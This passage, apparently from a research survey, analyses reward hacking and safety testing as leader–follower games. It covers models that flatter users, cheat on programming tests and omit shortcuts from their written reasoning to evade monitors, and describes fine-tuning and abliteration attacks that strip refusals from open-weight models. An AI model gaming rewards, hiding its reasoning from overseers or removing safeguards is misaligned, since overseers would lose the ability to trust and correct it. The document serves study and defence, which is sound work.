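The designer leads when a training run uses one frozen reward model or a fixed set of automatic tests. The designer also leads when a fixed reward steers a finished model, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The policy-first game fits iterative training best when developers retrain the reward model almost to convergence between policy updates, because the reward model then responds to the current policy.

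One training pipeline can contain both games. Within a round, the reward is fixed and the policy responds to it, so the designer moves first. Over many rounds, the reward model responds to the policy, so the policy moves first. Ordinary training algorithms solve only the game within a round. Strictly speaking, the developer leads in both games, since it chooses how the policy and the reward model learn.

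In the length example, a developer should want a policy that anticipates its own retraining, because the raters are accurate. If they overvalued length by 1 point per hundred words, the foresighted policy would settle on 250 words, which is best by the raters' standards but not by the designer's. That is still far better than the 500 words that ordinary training would reach. But if the raters can be fooled more selectively, by particular kinds of responses, a foresighted policy has a reason to write those responses, because they train the reward model to overrate similar ones.

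### Evaluations that leave something out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no designer can avoid reward hacking entirely. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an agent's work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.
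5. With $T$ tools, quality has at least $T + \alpha\, T(T-1)/2$ dimensions for some positive $\alpha$, because pairs of tools can interact.

Let $w_i$ be the true importance of dimension $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation. The agent behaves as if the weights were

$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$$

with $r_i = 0$ for dimensions that the evaluation misses. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, as opposed to the designer's real goal. Since missed dimensions lose the most weight relative to their importance, the agent gives them less effort than the designer would like.

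The distortion from an incomplete evaluation may be small even when it is unavoidable. Suppose there are two equally important dimensions, quality in each is the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only the first, with $r_1 = w_1 = 1$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the agent spends 80 percent of its effort on the first dimension, and total quality is 5 percent below the best possible. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, it spends 99 percent on the first, and the loss is 23 percent.

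The idea comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 work on employees with several tasks. When their pay depends on the tasks that are easy to measure, employees neglect the others. Wang and Huang's main addition is that a developer can often compute $r_i$ from the reward model, and so predict which dimensions a policy will neglect. For example, if raters reward pleasing answers more than the developer does, and accurate ones less, the theory predicts flattery.

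Wang and Huang describe one agent's best response to fixed weights. Nobody in their model chooses the evaluation, so "equilibrium" is a strong word for the result. Their proof holds for any positive weights, including the ones a designer would pick, but a designer who moved first in this model would make the weights tiny. With $r_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss in the two-dimension example falls to about 0.1 percent, because the agent's own objective already includes both dimensions and the agent always uses all its effort. Holmström and Milgrom similarly concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus. Developers use rewards largely because an AI system doesn't have the right objectives to begin with, and Wang and Huang's model leaves that out.

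The second axiom is also broader than the proof, which covers only evaluations that ignore some quality dimensions completely. An evaluation that reports the exact total of all quality dimensions is a single number, so it counts as one dimension, but an agent that maximized this number would do just what the designer wants.

Wang and Huang use the fifth axiom to argue that tools make hacking much worse. If $\alpha = 1$ and developers can evaluate five dimensions per tool, they cover 50 of 55 dimensions with ten tools but only 500 of 5,050 with a hundred. The paper concludes that the distortion must grow as coverage falls. Its own model doesn't support this without another assumption. With many equally important dimensions, square-root production and $\lambda = 0.5$, the share of total quality lost is:

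| Dimensions covered | Each covered dimension keeps a weight of 1 | Total evaluation weight stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 33% | 5.7% | 18% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

If each covered dimension keeps its weight, an evaluation that covers almost no dimensions has almost no influence, and the agent directs its effort according to its own concern for the goal. The loss grows steadily only if the same total weight falls on fewer and fewer dimensions. Agents' rewards may well work this way, since a few automatic checks often determine the whole score. Wang and Huang suggest a direct test, which is to give the same model more tools and measure its quality on dimensions outside the evaluation.

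They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. The evaluation would then depend on the agent's behavior, and a model with a fixed evaluation would no longer apply.

### Searching for exploits before training

A designer who leads can simulate the follower first, much as defenses against fine-tuning simulate an attacker. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a language model called the Hacker trains to score highly on a frozen reward model without being caught by a second network, the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A(y)$ that a response is genuine. The designer then freezes the Auditor and trains the real policy on

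$$r_{\text{gated}}(y) = r(y)\, A(y)^\gamma$$

The activations contain information that is missing from the score. On 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits with similarly high rewards, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 and 0.89, respectively, while the Auditor's averaged 0.89 and 0.21.

Those averages would solve the three-response problem. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the good response's reward becomes 0.79 and the exploit's 0.18, and the exploit's share falls from 88 to 0.5 percent. But if the Auditor mistook this exploit for a genuine response and gave it 0.89 as well, the share would be 66 percent. Beigi and colleagues report that the Auditor misclassifies 4 to 9 percent of responses, depending on the task and the type of response. Training favors the exploits that the Auditor misses, so exploits can become common even when its average error rate is low.

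In their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the method worked well:

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's output | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user who wrongly disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Cheats on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Solves programming problems on held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

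Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's output helps a lot, so much of the benefit comes from finding the exploits in advance. The Auditor adds to that benefit and also preserves more of the policy's ability. However, cheating on programming tests is still nearly five times as common as it was before reinforcement learning.

An Auditor trained on one exploit can also protect against some others. When Beigi and colleagues trained the Auditor only on giving in to users, it also shortened the needlessly long answers that ordinary training produces, from 347 tokens to 178. It reduced cheating on programming tests only from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, whereas an Auditor trained on that kind of cheating reduced it to 19.6 percent. Training a Hacker on one exploit can also increase another. A Hacker trained only on cheating at programming gave in to users 58.7 percent of the time, up from 36.2 percent,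 although nothing rewarded it for doing so.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A model's written reasoning often describes a shortcut before the model takes it, so auditing the reasoning can reveal the shortcut. But if the audit's result affects the reward, the policy can increase its reward by leaving that description out.

The best-response formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a policy works honestly 50 percent of the time, takes a shortcut openly 40 percent of the time and takes one silently 10 percent of the time. A penalty on openly discussed shortcuts that divides their odds by five changes these figures to about 74, 12 and 15 percent. Shortcuts become rarer overall, but silent ones become more common. A monitor that reads the reasoning then misses more than half of all shortcuts instead of a fifth.

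Beigi and colleagues use an Auditor that could face similar pressure, because its verdict also enters the reward. They therefore train it against a Hacker that tries to evade it, but freeze the Auditor before the real policy starts training.

### What the designer knows about the follower

The designer's commitment holds for the whole run if the reward stays frozen, but it ends as soon as someone retrains the reward model or patches an exploit. If the designer drops the KL penalty, the policy's problem can have more than one optimum. With the reward capped at 1, the good response and the exploit then tie, and every mixture of the two is optimal.

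The designer sets the follower's payoffs but may not fully understand them. For example, a designer with access to every weight of a learned reward model may still not know which responses the model scores too highly.

The assumption that the designer knows the follower's choice set is usually the weakest one. A language model can produce far more responses than anyone can check, and any of them might be an exploit. In the three-response example, the cap was easy to choose because the exploit was already on the list.

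The policy doesn't have access to the reward function either. It is trained only on the scores of the responses it samples, so it may fall well short of the best response. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of one in a billion and a reward of 20. At $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives it almost all the probability, but a training run that samples a million responses has only about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it unless the policy first moves toward it. A later run that explores more widely with the same reward may still find it.

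## What a robustness test shows about the worst case

A test of a safeguard can miss an attack because it never tries it, just as a training run can miss an exploit because it never samples it. Developers usually attack their own models before release. They can conclude that a safeguard that survives will hold after release only if the test attack was close to the follower's best response, had as large a budget as real attackers will have, and had the same aim. The tested system must also match the deployed one, and the judge must have scored the answers correctly.

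### The best attack anyone tried

Let $s(\theta,a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ on a model with weights $\theta$. An evaluator tries a list of attacks, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{test}}$, from the much larger set $\mathcal{A}$ open to real attackers, so

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{test}}} s(\theta,a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s(\theta,a)$$

The evaluator measures the left side, which is only a lower bound on the worst case. A claim of safety needs an upper bound. Suppose an evaluator tries attacks 1 to 3 on two defenses, and real attackers later think of attack 4:

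| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Best attack tried | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense A** | 5% | 12% | 8% | 12% | 85% |
| **Defense B** | 20% | 30% | 25% | 30% | 35% |

Both lower bounds are correct, but they favor defense A, which is much the worse choice.

Trying more attacks raises the bound slowly if good ones are rare. If one in a hundred settings of an attack works, 40 randomly chosen settings will all fail 67 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of finding one that works requires 299. A search that uses earlier results to choose later settings needs fewer. Measured success rates are also noisy, so the highest of many tends to be an overestimate. An evaluator should therefore rerun the attack with the highest rate on new prompts.

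The kind of attack can matter more than the number of trials. *INSEP* (2026), which introduces a defense against abliteration, compares seven defenses on Llama-3.2-1B. Under the worst abliteration attack, their harm scores differed by up to 0.83. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, all seven were within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four were worse than it. The paper leaves fine-tuning out of its main evaluation because fine-tuning doesn't separate the defenses, and warns that passing the remaining tests doesn't make a model robust to fine-tuning. Leaving it out is reasonable for ranking defenses against abliteration, but a developer about to publish weights should care most about the attack that none of the seven defenses helps much against, because attackers can choose it.

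Strong attacks on language models are also hard to search for. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, contrasts these models with image classifiers, where researchers could limit how far each pixel changed and follow gradients to nearly the worst change. Text is discrete, the set of possible prompts has no natural boundary, and there is no agreed formula for harmfulness to optimize. In 2025, when the paper was written, human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. This helps explain how Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defenses that had passed their developers' own tests.

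### Passing for the wrong reasons

The 72 continued fine-tuning runs by Zloczower and colleagues suggest that a safeguard can pass because the evaluator stopped too early. They borrow a check from Nicholas Carlini and colleagues' work on adversarial machine learning. The evaluator plots an attack's success against its number of iterations and confirms that doubling the iterations doesn't increase success. Stopping early matters because, as Casper and colleagues point out, even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A flat curve is good evidence but can mislead, as the sudden jump in the fifth round of abliteration against DDO showed.

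The evaluator can also be wrong about what the attacker wants. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful model with no limit on lost capability, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59 to 18 percent. Few attackers would want that model. But a strict limit can exclude models that some attackers would accept, because someone after a single piece of harmful information doesn't need a generally capable model, as Rando and colleagues note. Relaxing the limit from a 10 percent loss to 20 percent raised harmfulness further, so the result depends partly on the limit the evaluator chooses.

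The system tested is sometimes different from the one deployed. Some attacks on models that accept images encode a harmful request in a picture and send it with other text. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how researchers test guardrails, which screen for such attacks. The most widely used benchmark stores the plain request next to the text that the attacker sends, without marking which is which. If the test program passes the plain request to the guardrail, the guardrail gets information it would never have in deployment, and its score includes refusals it couldn't otherwise produce. This error can't occur in one of the programs studied, because its defense reads the model's answer and not the prompt. Companies also often update hosted models without notice, so outsiders can't tell which version a published result describes.

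Judges can overcount or undercount harmful answers. According to Rando and colleagues, many count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and some attacks fool the judge along with the model, so a strong attack can look weak. A defense can also miss the same harmful answers that the judge misses. Suppose an undefended model gives 500 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, and the judge recognizes 400 of them. A defense that uses the same judge as a filter blocks those 400 and gets a measured attack success rate of zero, while the true rate is 10 percent.

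### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers assumed that attackers could remove the model's refusals and asked how dangerous the resulting model would be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The simulated attacker is technically skilled, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. It also has OpenAI's reinforcement learning software, which real attackers lack. The researchers first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology,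 they trained it to browse the web and gave it specialist data, some of it aimed at its weakest skill, finding errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and saved professional-level challenges for the final test.

The fine-tuned model was compared mainly with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Cybersecurity training helped little, as the model finished 3 points behind o3 on the professional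 challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses these results to assess whether attackers could bring the model up to High and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned versions had not reached High. OpenAI thought a significant advance in biology was unlikely, because another open model already scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to the decision to release.

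Showing that attackers couldn't reach High requires an upper bound on what they can achieve, and the experiment could supply only a lower one. OpenAI acknowledges this about its hacking scores. Still, the lower bound may be fairly close to the true maximum. The attacker was better equipped than most real ones, and taking a vote among many attempts didn't improve the biology results. In cybersecurity, supervised training and better selection among possible actions added at most 4 points. Repeated attempts helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimate that 367 attempts per challenge would raise success on the professional set to 75 percent. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

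Other limits make the bound looser. The researchers used fairly little training data and simple tools, and a real attacker might restore biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also tested a near-final version of the model, which they describe as similar in capability to the released one.

The comparison with other open models is more convincing. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those models, so they underestimated what attackers could get from them and, if anything, overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But such a comparison quickly goes out of date. Two of the three other open models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss.

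METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the method before the release, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. For example, METR had asked for extra checks on one important biology test. OpenAI found that an early version overestimated performance, corrected it and tested every model again. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. Outsiders therefore can't check how OpenAI got from the published scores to its conclusion.

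The review was also narrow. METR could recommend only work that OpenAI could complete in 14 business days, and OpenAI didn't ask it to consider better-funded actors, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. Even so, when Casper and colleagues examined ten popular families of open language models from 2025, they found tampering tests described only in the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

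### Searching across models and attacks

OpenAI devoted many resources to attacking one model, while Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run attacks that need fewer resources on many models. Two of TamperBench's nine attacks fine-tune a model on harmless data, to represent accidental tampering. Six fine-tune it on harmful data in various forms, and one perturbs its internal representations while it runs.

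For each model and attack, its 40-trial search approximates the solution of a constrained problem. With $H$ for the StrongREJECT score after the attack, $U$ for MMLU-Pro accuracy after it and $U_0$ for accuracy before, the problem is

$$\max_{a}\; H(\theta,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\theta,a) \ge 0.9\,U_0(\theta)$$

To save computation, Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions as their only measure of capability. This seems adequate, since when that score fell by at least 10 percent, scores on other tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding usually did too.

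No model withstood every attack, and the undefended ones with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst scores of 0.86 to 0.90. The most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which builds jailbreak techniques into the fine-tuning data. But its average score of 0.84 was only slightly higher than the 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all weights and the 0.81 for LoRA. A more inventive method adds little once an attacker has tuned the settings. Size didn't help either, since Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 in a smaller trial with LoRA and the 8-billion-weight version reached 0.83.

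TAR was a partial exception. It lowered Llama-3-8B's worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but the defended model got only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 percent without the defense. The capability limit is relative to each model's score before the attack, so an attacked TAR model could meet it with 16 percent. A model that weak would be useless to an attacker who needs the original model's ability and to most honest users.

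These scores are still lower bounds, since a real attacker can run more than 40 trials. That matters much less here than in the gpt-oss study, because a high lower bound is enough to show that a safeguard fails. The choice of judge matters more for small differences between models. Changes in StrongREJECT scores correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with changes in three other measures of harmfulness.

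### Attackers with limits

No open model could pass a test against an unlimited attacker. As Rando and colleagues point out, anyone who has the weights can in principle edit them, so "unfinetunable" can only mean that useful edits are hard to make. Every defense will look worthless to an evaluator who ignores that difficulty.

Hossain and colleagues also tried a deliberately weak LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data. They tuned two defenses against it and then searched again for the best attack on each defended model. Tuning one of the defenses, Booster, cut the weak attack's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. But against the full-strength attack, no version of either defense kept the score below 0.82. A developer publishing weights should plan for the strong attack, though the weak one may be more realistic for a fine-tuning service that caps training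 and screens its customers' data.

The cost of an attack matters even if every attack eventually works. Suppose 200 people want to misuse a model, a defense raises the cost of breaking it from \$100 to \$10,000, and only five of them would pay that much. If each has to break the model alone, the defense stops 195 people, but a worst-case test shows only that the model can be broken. If the first to succeed publishes the result, the defense stops nobody for long. The value of delay depends on what else will become available. If a comparable model without safeguards will appear within six months, a defense that lasts six months prevents nearly as much harm as a permanent one.

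A small added risk can also justify a release, but small additions accumulate. If each of five releases scores 3 points higher than the best open model before it, each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, even though open models gain 15 points in total. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### Where to send the inspectors

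Evaluators have limited budgets too. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose treating AI oversight as a Stackelberg security game. An auditor with too few reviewers to check everything commits to a random inspection schedule, and an attacker who knows the odds picks a target. If the auditor inspects target $t$ with probability $c_t$, the attacker expects

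$$c_t\,U_a^c(t) + (1-c_t)\,U_a^u(t)$$

where $U_a^c(t)$ and $U_a^u(t)$ are the attacker's payoffs when the target is covered and uncovered.

For example, suppose an auditor can check either medical or coding uses of a model each day. An attack that escapes inspection does 6 units of harm in medicine or 3 in coding, an inspected attack does none, and the attacker gains whatever the auditor loses. If the auditor always checks medicine, the attacker targets coding and the auditor loses 3. If the auditor checks each half the time, the attacker targets medicine and the expected loss is still 3. Checking medicine two thirds of the time lowers the expected loss to 2 whichever target the attacker chooses, and no other split guarantees a lower loss.

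Los Angeles International Airport and the US Coast Guard have used security games to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues suggest three uses for these games in AI: checking human feedback for deliberate corruption, assigning reviewers to different areas before a release, and deciding which model should handle which task. No experiments have tested these uses yet.

It also depends on knowing how much harm each failure would do. If an attack on coding really does 6 units of harm, the two-thirds schedule loses 4, more than an even split would. If the auditor fails to list a kind of misuse, nobody inspects for it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that tasks for language models are open-ended, unlike a fixed list of airport terminals, and that payoffs can shift quickly.

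They also acknowledge that attackers would rarely know the full schedule, but consider it cautious to assume that they do. That assumption is cautious in a zero-sum game and may be in a general-sum game too, because a reviewer who can check several areas can usually choose to check only some of them. Korzhyk and colleagues show that under this condition the reviewer can use the same mix of checks whether or not the attacker watches.

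The attacker in their game can also represent accidental failures, but this is harder to justify because accidents don't seek out uninspected targets. Suppose accidents occur on 10 percent of days in medicine and 60 percent in coding, and the harms are still 6 and 3. The reviewer should then always check coding, which gives an expected loss of 0.6 a day, compared with 1.4 under the schedule designed for an attacker.

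### What an evaluator should report

Casper and colleagues find no standard procedure for tampering tests. The two large studies report different parts of what a reader would need:

| | Wallace and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choice set | Mainly reinforcement learning, plus a few alternatives | Nine attacks, 40 trials per model for each |
| Budget curve | Training steps and repeated attempts, on some tests | Two attack strengths, for two defenses |
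| Capability retained | General benchmarks | MMLU-Pro, with a 10 percent limit |
| Undefended reference | None, since they weren't testing a tamper defense | The same models without defenses |
| Outside option | Three open models, and o3 | Not assessed |

A description of the choice set should list the attacks that the evaluator left out, as *INSEP* does with fine-tuning. The budget curve should continue until breaking the model costs more than the attacker's outside option. It should give money and working time as well as steps, since a step can cost almost nothing. Results at several capability limits would let readers apply their own view of what attackers need. Without results for an undefended model, readers can't tell whether a harmfulness score of 0.5 means that the defense halved the damage or did nothing. Evaluators should also give a date for the outside option, state which version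 of the system they tested, and say how often people checked the judge's verdicts.

They should also separate theorems from measurements. A theorem covers every attack that meets its assumptions, so readers need to know whether real attackers meet them. Self-RedTeam's guarantee, for instance, holds only at an equilibrium that training may not reach. A measurement covers only the attacks that someone ran. If the highest score in 40 trials with each of nine attacks was 0.76, compared with 0.88 without the defense, a paper can report that result, but it would need a proof to claim that no attack can score higher. Rando and colleagues see little hope of such a proof while neither harm nor the set of possible attacks has a formal definition.
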